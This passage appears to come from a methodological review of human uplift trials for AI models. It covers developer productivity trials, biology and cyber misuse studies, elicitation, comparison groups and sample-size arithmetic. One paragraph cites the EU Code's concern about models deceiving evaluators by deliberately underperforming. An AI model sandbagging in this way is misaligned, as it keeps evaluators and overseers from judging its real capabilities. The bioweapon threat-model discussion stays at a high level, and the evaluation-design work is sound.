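| AI-assisted code needed more work after review | 15 minutes on average, against 9 without AI | The difference was not significant |
| Developers used AI badly | Only 44% had used Cursor before | Those who had used it slowed down similarly |
| Waiting for AI took time | About 4% of working time | Some developers hardly waited |
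| Better elicitation would have helped | Developers used little of the models' computing capacity | Earlier trials found speed-ups with similarly light use |

These subgroup comparisons are fragile, as the one for experience with Cursor shows. The only developer initially known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25 per cent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having used it for over 100 hours, and including that developer's tasks reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

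Becker and colleagues had better evidence against the remaining six possible causes. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24 per cent, so an unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause. Cheating was rare, with AI appearing in three of 54 labelled recordings of tasks that did not allow it. Developers who completed every assigned task slowed down by 21 per cent. Measuring time from screen recordings instead of self-reports, or using other statistical methods, made almost no difference. Most developers used models that were among the best available. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be a measurement error, but it applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their code well.

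### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, using newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing AI changed completion time by −18 per cent among the returning developers (95 per cent confidence interval −38 to +9) and by −4 per cent among the new ones (−15 to +9).

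Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, although neither interval excludes a slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable because more developers were declining to take part so that they could keep using AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take them 20 by hand.

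An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten developers have tasks that each take two hours without AI. Three are enthusiasts, and AI halves their time on every task. For the other seven, AI halves the time on 30 per cent of tasks and cuts it by 5 per cent on the rest.

| Who and what enters the trial | Mean time with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| All ten developers, all tasks | 1.44 hours | −28% |
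| The enthusiasts decline | 1.63 hours | −18.5% |
| The others also withhold every task that AI would halve | 1.90 hours | −5% |

Random assignment works perfectly in all three rows. The estimate shrinks because the trial covers fewer of the people and tasks that benefit most. A larger sample recruited in the same way would give a more precise estimate, but still of the wrong quantity.

Some developers also failed to complete tasks after learning they could not use AI, and one completed none of them. This is a different problem because it happens after randomisation, so the tasks completed with and without AI are no longer alike. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour without AI and half take three, and AI saves 20 per cent on each. If developers abandon half of the three-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls from 2 hours to 1.67. The average with AI is 1.6 hours,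 so the measured saving is only 4 per cent. Adjusting for forecast difficulty would correct some of this error.

Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than their estimates, but call their data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. Their argument assumes that developers can recognise the tasks on which AI helps them most. The first trial partly supports this assumption, since its participants overestimated AI's benefit but were roughly right about where it was greatest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, examines how much selection might have lowered the estimated speed-up. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6 per cent and reaches about 20 per cent by giving more weight to the tasks and developers with the largest apparent gains. Its author chose values that favoured a high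 result, so the 20 per cent is a possible speed-up if selection was strong, not a best estimate.

Comparing the two trials does not isolate the effect of better tools either. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. The ten who returned may differ from the six who did not. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

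### The alternatives

Becker and colleagues proposed six ways forward. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving every developer the same fixed task would stop them from holding tasks back, but the task would be less realistic than their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent this, but people would be even more reluctant to join, and the trial would need many more of them. The other three options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

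A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, and estimating uplift over no AI would still require the no-AI condition that people dislike.

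Questionnaires are cheaper than trials, but the overestimates in the first trial give good reason to distrust them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding agents, but treated the result as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

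### Time, code and released software

Time savings can mislead partly because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half the day writing documents and half writing code, with each item taking an hour. AI then halves the time needed for code. The original four documents and four pieces of code now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 per cent. But in eight hours the engineer now produces four documents and eight pieces of code, which would once have taken 12 hours, an uplift of 50 per cent. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code, it rises by 41 per cent. A developer who uses AI for many low-value extras could report a large time saving while producing little additional value.

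METR's 2025 trial avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomisation. If it had used lines of code as its outcome, it might have found that AI made developers faster rather than slower. With AI, developers wrote 47 per cent more code per forecast hour but took 19 per cent longer, so they wrote roughly 24 per cent more code per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). The increase in code was not statistically significant.

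*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that in June 2025 set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the monthly average of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) had more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. When developers were compared with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, AI was associated with a 46 per cent increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual threshold. The company did not assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

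The company met its target, but each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and his colleagues could not measure how much the extra code accomplished or whether customers received more software.

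Releases are closer to what customers receive, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured them for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

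| Outcome per developer | Output relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of them. They attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as review. This study was not randomised either. A release can also contain anything from one small fix to a year's work, so counting releases could understate the gain if developers made fewer but larger ones.

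Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also identify review as the bottleneck, using data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. METR's trials would miss much of this extra review time, because they counted the time developers spent on their own tasks but not the time colleagues spent reviewing the results.

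## Choosing the model, the access conditions and the comparison group

METR's second trial had problems because developers did not want to work without AI. Researchers therefore have to choose what the comparison group may use as carefully as they choose the model. These choices differed across the seven cases. The first case has two rows here because RAND and OpenAI ran separate studies.

| Study | Model | Safeguards | Tools and other help | Comparison group |
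|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans (2024) | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | On | Internet, short guide to prompting | Internet only |
| OpenAI, attack plans (2024) | GPT-4 | On for students, off for experts | Internet | Internet only |
| Anthropic, release trial (2025) | Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 | Off | Extended reasoning and research tools | Basic internet resources |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology questions (2026) | Choice of models from three companies | On | Internet | Internet without language models |
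| Active Site, laboratory work (2026) | Choice of models from three companies | Classifiers off, trained refusals left in | Internet, four hours of training | Internet with AI summaries blocked, same training |
| RAND, cyberattack tasks (2026) | Several, including o3 and GPT-5 | On | Models used as chatbots | No AI tools |
| Oxford, medical symptoms (2026) | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ | Not at issue | Chatbot in place of usual sources | Usual sources |
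| METR, software development (2025) | Any, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Not at issue | Cursor and other coding tools | Same developers on other tasks, without generative AI |

The studies differ in too many conditions for anyone to rank the models by comparing uplift between studies. All the misuse studies in the table compared a model with no model, although an attacker who lost access to one chatbot would probably use another.

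### The public product or a version without safeguards

To find out what a chatbot is doing now, researchers should test the public product, including its refusals, filters and usage limits. To find out what would follow if those protections failed, they need a version without them. A trial with both versions can also measure what the safeguards prevent:

- present effect: E[Y(public product)] − E[Y(comparison)]
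- effect if safeguards fail: E[Y(safeguards off)] − E[Y(comparison)]
- uplift that safeguards prevent: E[Y(safeguards off)] − E[Y(public product)]

The comparison group drops out of the last line, so a team interested only in the safeguards could do without one.

Suppose the public product raises novices' success rate by one percentage point and the version with safeguards off raises it by six. If the developer puts the chance of the safeguards failing at 10 per cent, the expected uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5 points. The 10 per cent has to come from security testing, because the trial cannot measure it. It should cover events such as theft of the model or a bypass that spreads online, but not participants who got past a refusal during the trial, since their successes are already counted in the public product's one-point uplift.

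If anyone can download a model, the result with safeguards off is close to the model's present effect for people who can remove the safeguards themselves or have access to a copy that someone else has modified.

A report that describes a model as having "safeguards off" should also state separately whether the developer removed trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. The models in Active Site's trial ran without classifiers but could still refuse requests, so the trial falls somewhere between safeguards on and safeguards off.

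The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both kinds of version. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. For risk assessment, the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a model as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, equally advanced ones with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. Developers who sign must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model.

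### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation is everything done after training to draw out what a model can do, from careful prompts to external tools. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating models. In an uplift study, the level of elicitation determines which users the results apply to.

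| Level | What participants receive | Whose results it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The ordinary chat window | People using the product today |
| Guided | Tested prompts and instruction | People who have learned common techniques |
| Equipped | Search, code execution or agent software | People who have good tools built by others |
| Adapted | A model trained further for the task | A group that can retrain models, or its customers |

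Under-elicitation means getting less from a model than its users eventually will. In a trial, this lowers the model group's results but not the comparison group's, so uplift looks too small. In RAND's cyberattack tasks, for example, almost everyone using chatbots got stuck on the harder chains, but a few months later newer models running as agents solved the same challenges.

The best randomised evidence on the size of the problem comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far chatbots could change people's opinions on political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points. The paper also estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, training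 and personal information would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. A study of the average condition would therefore have missed about two-fifths of the effect that a determined person could achieve.

More elaborate prompts do not always elicit better performance. Prompts based on two respected persuasion techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the simple prompt. A team that tries only one clever prompt may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

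The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with the most serious risks, calls for developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They should minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of models deceiving evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. Suggested methods include more computing time, supporting software, tools, further training and better prompts. At a minimum, elicitation must match what misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could manage, and it must match the settings in which people will use the model, including software already built around similar models.

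Researchers can apply the rule about misuse actors only if the scenario describes those actors in enough detail. The Code's glossary gives this kind of detail for outside groups that might steal a model, describing them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similarly precise description of misuse actors would let researchers decide whether to offer participants a chat window, an agent or a retrained model.

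The Code's requirements conflict when the attacker is a novice. A novice could not retrain a model or write an agent, so matching the novice's own ability might mean offering only the chat window. But the Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and many novices could install an agent that somebody else wrote. Researchers can meet both requirements by building the tools themselves and giving them to novices. The trial then estimates what novices could achieve once others have done the technical work, which is more useful for deciding whether to release the model.

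The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with this part of the Code. It records practices including flexible limits on the length of a model's work and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the pass@5 score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. This score is a fair measure of elicitation for a user who can recognise the successful attempt, but a novice who can't tell which answer is right gains much less. Researchers could detect that difference only by running a trial with people.

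Strong elicitation is also only a guess about future use, because users may invent better tools than the researchers tested, or may never adopt the tested ones. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements. It lists human uplift studies as an example of a suitable evaluation but does not require them.

### What the comparison group may use

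People have more than one alternative to the model, although NAAIMES (2026) describes the alternative as a "status quo" in a best-practice document. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that even early studies of AI coding assistants compared them with editors that already autocompleted lines of code.

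Suppose 15 per cent of novices complete a task with a new model. The uplift depends on what everyone else has:

| Comparison group | Success rate | Uplift | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with AI features blocked | 5% | +10 points | What does the model add to a web without AI? |
| Ordinary search, including AI summaries | 8% | +7 points | What does it add to what people already meet by default? |
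| An older or open-weight model | 10% | +5 points | What would change if this model joined those already available? |
| A human adviser | 25% | −10 points | Could it replace a knowledgeable helper? |

All four figures could be correct. Blocking AI summaries in search results, as Active Site did, isolates what language models contribute, but fewer and fewer people search the web without them. Leaving the summaries on makes the comparison more realistic but harder to repeat, because the search company can change them at any time.

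For a release decision, the most relevant comparison is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because attackers will still have it whether or not the new model is released. They can rely less on an older model that its developer can switch off.

When the comparison group has a human expert adviser, as in Anthropic's substitution test, a null result may mean that the model has removed the need for novices to recruit an expert. To support that claim, the team should decide in advance how much worse novices could do with the model than with the expert and the model still count as a substitute, then check whether the confidence interval excludes any larger shortfall.

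### The drifting baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, what the comparison group has access to in a particular study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results between studies or over time. Both shift as AI spreads through ordinary software. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large overall change.

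Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task is 5 per cent with the internet alone, and five successive models raise it to 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 per cent. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, it finds an uplift of two points every time. A rule that requires stronger safeguards when uplift reaches five points would never apply, even though the success rate has tripled.

A fixed baseline avoids this but ignores what attackers could do anyway. The two comparisons fit together, since

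total uplift = E[Y(new model) − Y(older model)] + E[Y(older model) − Y(internet only)]

A developer could use the total to decide how much protection the world needs, and the first term to judge what its own release would change. Measuring both requires three groups. The internet-only group also gets harder to recreate each year, because participants bring what they have already learned from chatbots.

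### The price of another group

Each extra comparison costs more than it first appears to. For two success rates, p₀ and p₁, with average p̄, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

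| Success rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | About 140 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |
| 10% and 15% | About 685 |

Halving the difference roughly triples the required sample. The sample is larger in the last row than in the middle one, although the difference is the same, because results vary more by chance when success rates are closer to 50 per cent.

A trial that compares the new model with the internet alone therefore needs about 280 people. Adding an older model to test whether the new one improves on it raises the total to about 2,055. At the average cost of Active Site's trial, about $12,400 per participant, the smaller trial would cost $3.5 million and the larger one $25 million. These figures are overestimates because most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed, according to METR's account of it, but a larger laboratory trial would also need more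 benches and supervisors.

Few teams can pay for every useful comparison, so they should choose the one the decision depends on and say which questions it leaves open. Adding a small third group "for context" tends to produce a result too imprecise to interpret.

### Testing many conditions at once

In a factorial design, researchers randomise two or more features independently, so every participant helps to answer more than one question. Suppose 280 people each talk to one of two models, which follows one of two prompts:

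| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 people | 70 people |
| Model B | 70 people | 70 people |

The comparisons between models and between prompts each have 140 people per group. Two separate trials of the same size would need 560 people in total.

Hackenburg and colleagues applied this principle in three online experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a chatbot trying to move them towards a set position, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 17 base models, and the researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

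The second experiment included a two-by-two design in which the researchers applied neither, either or both of two training methods to a small and a large version of Llama. One method trained the model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a separate "reward model" to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent that one. Choosing replies with the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points. Further training added only 0.26 points, which was not significant, and there was no clear sign that combining the methods helped.

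With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without access to a leading model could get a similar effect from a weaker one through better elicitation. A study that compared only the standard models would have made the small Llama look much less worrying.

Even in a study this large, the researchers could randomly assign people to models but could not randomize the size of the models. Among models they had trained for conversation in the same way, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Among models that developers had trained in different ways, the increase was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. In this second set, the effect of size could not be separated from the effects of everything else the developers had done.

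Political persuasion suits factorial designs because each observation takes little time to collect. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a rating scale registers small changes that a pass-or-fail task would miss. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compares several models and prompts across political issues.

Laboratory trials are at the other extreme, with few participants who each take part for many hours. The roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations took about 14,000 hours in total. Active Site's 153 participants could attend for 156 hours each, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. Dividing those participants among all combinations of 17 models and eight prompts would have left about one person per combination.

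A costly trial could still use a small factorial design if the extra feature, such as more laboratory training, can be given to people with or without a model. But many features of interest, including safeguards, prompts and agent software, apply only to people who have a model. Testing one of these in Active Site's trial would have meant splitting its model group of 77 into groups of 38 and 39.

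A factorial trial also works best when the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others. Agent software, for example, may help a great deal when the model answers freely but hardly at all when it refuses. The average effect of the software would then describe neither situation, and detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

### Leakage into the comparison group

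When people in the comparison group use AI anyway, Paskov and colleagues call it contamination, and they distinguish it from spillover, in which someone with the model passes on what they learned. If a share c of the comparison group uses the model and benefits as much as the model group, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

Suppose the true success rates are 5 per cent without the model and 15 per cent with it, and one person in five in the comparison group cheats by using the model. That group's success rate rises to 7 per cent, and the measured uplift falls from ten percentage points to eight. The number of people needed per group then rises from about 140 to about 240, so even leakage that looks minor can leave the planned trial too small.

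AI use in the comparison group probably weakened Active Site's comparison only slightly. The four people in that group who admitted to using AI said they did so in no more than a quarter of sessions. This relies on participants' honesty, since the study blocked AI only on the devices they used during sessions.

High pay for good results makes cheating more tempting, according to Paskov and colleagues, although it also makes participants try as hard as a motivated attacker would. Teams can reduce spillover by scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level at which people interact, for example by assigning whole teams or classes to a condition. This requires a larger sample, because members of a team tend to get similar results. With teams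 of five and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates, the sample must be 1.8 times as large (1 + 4 × 0.2).

### Models that change during the trial

An update can change a model's persuasiveness and accuracy without changing its name. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o and found that the one from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. That difference is more than twice the gain they predicted from a tenfold increase in computing power. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims. A team that recorded only "GPT-4o" would not have known which version it had studied.

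The simplest protection is to fix the model version, as the guidelines recommend. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a dated snapshot for the length of a study. A fixed version clearly defines the estimand, though the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

A trial can instead add new models as they are released, as Active Site's did. It should then start both groups together, so that they work over the same dates, and record which model version produced each reply. Even then, the results can reveal little about any one model, because participants had the most practice by the time they used the newest one.

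### Expectations that cannot be blinded

Participants in an uplift study always know whether they are using a chatbot, so the study can't hide who has the treatment, as drug trials do by giving the comparison group a dummy pill. Those who have a chatbot may try harder because they expect to succeed, or check its answers less because they trust it. Those without one may give up early.

Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat expectations as a distortion or as a realistic part of using AI. Which is appropriate depends on the study's claim. Expectations belong in a study of what a public product does, because the product's reputation is part of what is being tested, but they distort an estimate of how much the model's advice helps. They also make it harder to compare studies done at different times, when people thought differently about AI.

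Scorers can work without knowing who had the model, which protects the marking from bias, but participants still know their own group, and this can affect how hard they try. Giving the comparison group an older model reduces this effect, because everyone then expects help from AI. If both models use the same interface, participants need not know which one they have. The first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared chatbots with both a human condition and a placebo. A laboratory trial has no obvious placebo, because participants would soon notice if a chatbot had nothing useful to offer.

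### Recurring trials

The EU Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design, testing and analysis. A laboratory trial takes far longer, so Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months. For decision-makers who need constant evidence, he suggests a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

Reusing an old comparison group would save a continuous trial money but could overstate the model's uplift. Suppose 5 per cent of that group succeeded in the first year, and better videos and search tools would have raised the figure to 9 per cent by the third. If 15 per cent succeed with the latest model, the old comparison gives an uplift of ten percentage points and a current one gives six. Continuing to assign some newcomers to work without the model avoids this error and also measures how the baseline changes.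 It will be hard to find people who agree to this, as METR found with software developers.

The Code could help outside researchers run such trials. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need both versions to measure what the safeguards prevent. Developers are exempt if they can show that the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

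Companies already stagger some releases, and they could use these to study beneficial uses. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested comparing people who receive a product early with those still waiting for it. The comparison is fair if the order of access depends on something like server capacity and is unrelated to how skilled or eager the users are. This would not work for safeguards-off models, because companies do not release them to the public in stages.

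## Choosing whom to study and to whom the result applies

A trial's result can mislead because of who took part, even when both groups have the right tools. Active Site's volunteers were mostly students from around Boston, but readers used the result to argue about terrorists. In most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the research teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Researchers can sometimes correct for the difference between such a sample and the people of interest, but only if those people had some chance of taking part.

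### Who takes part and who finishes

A study's target population, the sample it recruits and the people who finish can differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* examined a scenario in which a novice learns laboratory skills without outside help. Participants had to be free for half of every working day for eight weeks and accept random assignment to a condition, which ruled out most people with a full-time job. Of the 153 who joined, 128 attended often enough to count as finishers.

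Comparing only the participants who finish can mislead if access to the model affects who stays. Suppose each group starts with 60 able people and 40 less able ones. With or without the model, half of the able people succeed, as do 10 per cent of the less able people who finish. The model's only effect is to keep all the less able people in the study, whereas 20 of them quit without it.

| | Model group | Comparison group |
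|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Finished | 100 | 80 |
| Succeeded | 34 | 32 |
| Success rate among all who started | 34% | 32% |
| Success rate among finishers | 34% | 40% |

The model produced two extra successes, but analyzing only the people who finished makes it appear harmful. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by including everyone in the group to which they were assigned. Active Site lost 13 people from its model group and 12 from the other. The similar numbers are reassuring, but the people who left could still have differed between the groups.

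A team that counts everyone who leaves the study as a failure is assuming that an attacker in the same position would also have stopped. That assumption is reasonable for someone who became discouraged after repeated failed attempts, but not for someone who left to start a summer job. The team should therefore record why people leave.

### When reweighting works

If the effect of access differs between kinds of people, the average depends on the mix. Researchers can estimate the effect for each kind and then weight it by that kind's share of the target population:

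effect in target = sum of (share of target × effect) over all kinds of people

Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the scores of chatbot beginners by 2 points and those of experienced users by 10.

| | Effect | Share of sample | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2 points | 80% | 30% |
| Experienced users | 10 points | 20% | 70% |
| Average effect | | 3.6 points | 7.6 points |

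The trial's average effect is less than half the effect in the target population, even though the randomisation was sound. Reweighting corrects this but makes the estimate less precise, because most of the weight now falls on the smallest part of the sample. In this example, if scores vary equally in both groups, the confidence interval becomes about 60 per cent wider. The trial would need about two and a half times as many people to regain that precision, unless the team had recruited a larger share of experienced users from the start.

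*Improving trial generalizability using observational studies* (2020) distinguishes between generalising a result to the larger population from which the sample came and transporting it to a different population. Researchers in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots mainly had to generalise from members of an online panel to the British public. Researchers studying misuse nearly always have to transport their results from volunteers to people who would never volunteer.

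Either way, the calculation needs two assumptions. First, within each kind of person, the average effect must be the same inside and outside the trial. If the experienced users in the trial were also unusually patient, and patience makes a chatbot more useful, 10 points would be too high an estimate for experienced users in general. Second, every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the sample.

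Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of joining the trial, because there are no results from that group to weight. Suppose the target population is 30 per cent beginners, 50 per cent experienced users and 20 per cent trained specialists, and no specialists joined the trial. If the effect is 2 points for beginners and 10 points for experienced users, these two groups contribute 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.6 points, to the overall average. If the effect on specialists could be anything from −5 to 30 points, the overall average lies between 4.6 and 11.6 points.

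*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines the "transportable population" as the members of the target population who had some chance of entering the trial, given the traits that alter the effect. If motivation alters the effect and only motivated people would join, the result does not carry over to less motivated people, even if the researchers measured motivation. Researchers can recruit the missing kinds of people, restrict the claim to the transportable population, or give a range like the one above and defend its limits.

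### Novices or experts

Much of the debate after Active Site's trial in 2026 was about whether it had tested the right people. Supporters of testing novices argued that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a large scale. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates would then have about 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. Each expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, voicing a similar concern about AI in the hands of "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

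Novices also give a trial a clear baseline. They can be defined by a simple rule about previous experience, and few can do the task unaided, which leaves plenty of room for a model to help. They still differ a good deal in ability, as Active Site's results showed.

People who would rather test experts reply that a factor of 1,500 is plausible when a novice's chance of success is close to zero. The calculation also assumes intent is equally common in both groups. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. But some experts do intend harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

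The more persuasive argument for studying experts is timing. Active Site itself suggests that experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, which novices often cannot. If so, models will help people with some training before they help novices. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards could release several models that help trained people.

The evidence that experts benefit first is mixed. In RAND's and Meta's cyberattack trials, the less skilled participants seemed to gain more, and an expert who can already do a task has nothing to gain on it. Experts are most likely to benefit first on tasks just beyond their ability. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that uplift may depend on expertise. It cites CRISPR-GPT, a system built on language models that junior researchers used to carry out successful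 gene-editing experiments, though their success does not show how they would have done without it.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, offer a way to compare many weak actors with a few powerful ones. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Very few actors have much power. In a simplified version with two kinds of actor, the calculation is:

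expected successes = number of actors × (chance per step)^(number of steps)

The following invented figures show how much depends on the length of the chain:

| Steps | 1,000 weak actors, 20% chance per step | 10 powerful actors, 90% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 8.1 |

When the chain has many steps, nearly all the risk comes from a few powerful actors. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion and adds that weaker actors can quickly become the larger source of risk as the number of steps falls. An AI agent that completes steps for its user in effect shortens the chain.

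A model that only improves the odds at each step can matter too. If it raised the weak actors' chance per step from 20 to 40 per cent in the six-step chain, their expected successes would rise from 0.06 to 4.1. Raising the powerful actors' chance from 90 to 95 per cent would add only 2.0 expected successes. So a model may not add the most risk in the group that poses most of it today.

That reasoning fails if one step is a severe bottleneck. Suppose weak actors had a 1 in 100,000 chance at one of the six steps. Even if help made success at the other five certain, 1,000 such actors would together have only 0.01 expected successes. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new agent behaves outside the laboratory is such a step, and that only well-resourced groups could manage it. His argument is theoretical and covers only new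 agents with very large consequences, so it gives little reassurance about smaller attacks.

The choice between novices and experts therefore depends on the threat model and on which step each group gets stuck at. Researchers have paid too little attention to people in between, such as science graduates who know the theory but have never carried out the procedure. Los Alamos and Active Site both recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, so their trials cannot show how much a model would help someone with more.

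### A crossover trial for experts

Experts are scarce, and two people with the same title can differ greatly in skill, so an ordinary randomised trial of experts would be small and imprecise. Participants in the 2026 debate suggested grouping experts by degree and years of experience, then using a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it. Half of the experts start with the model and the rest without it.

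Comparing experts with themselves helps most when a person's two scores go closely together. If their correlation is ρ, and the uplift is about the same for everyone, then

people needed in a crossover trial ÷ people needed in a two-group trial = (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

If experts' scores with and without the model have a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial with 20 experts is as precise as an ordinary trial with 200. The reduction in sample size is smaller if the model helps some experts much more than others.

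The weakness of the design is carry-over, meaning that what people learn in the first session affects the second. Let u be the uplift, s the general effect of going second, and c the extra benefit that someone working without the model gets from having used it earlier. The change from the first session to the second is:

- for people who start without the model: u + s
- for people who start with the model: −u + s + c

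Half the difference between the two is u − c/2, so s cancels out but carry-over does not. If the true uplift is 10 points and what people learned from the model still adds 6 points after they lose access, the trial's estimate will be 7 points. Carry-over can also be negative, because people who have come to rely on the model may do worse when they lose it. The estimate is then too high.

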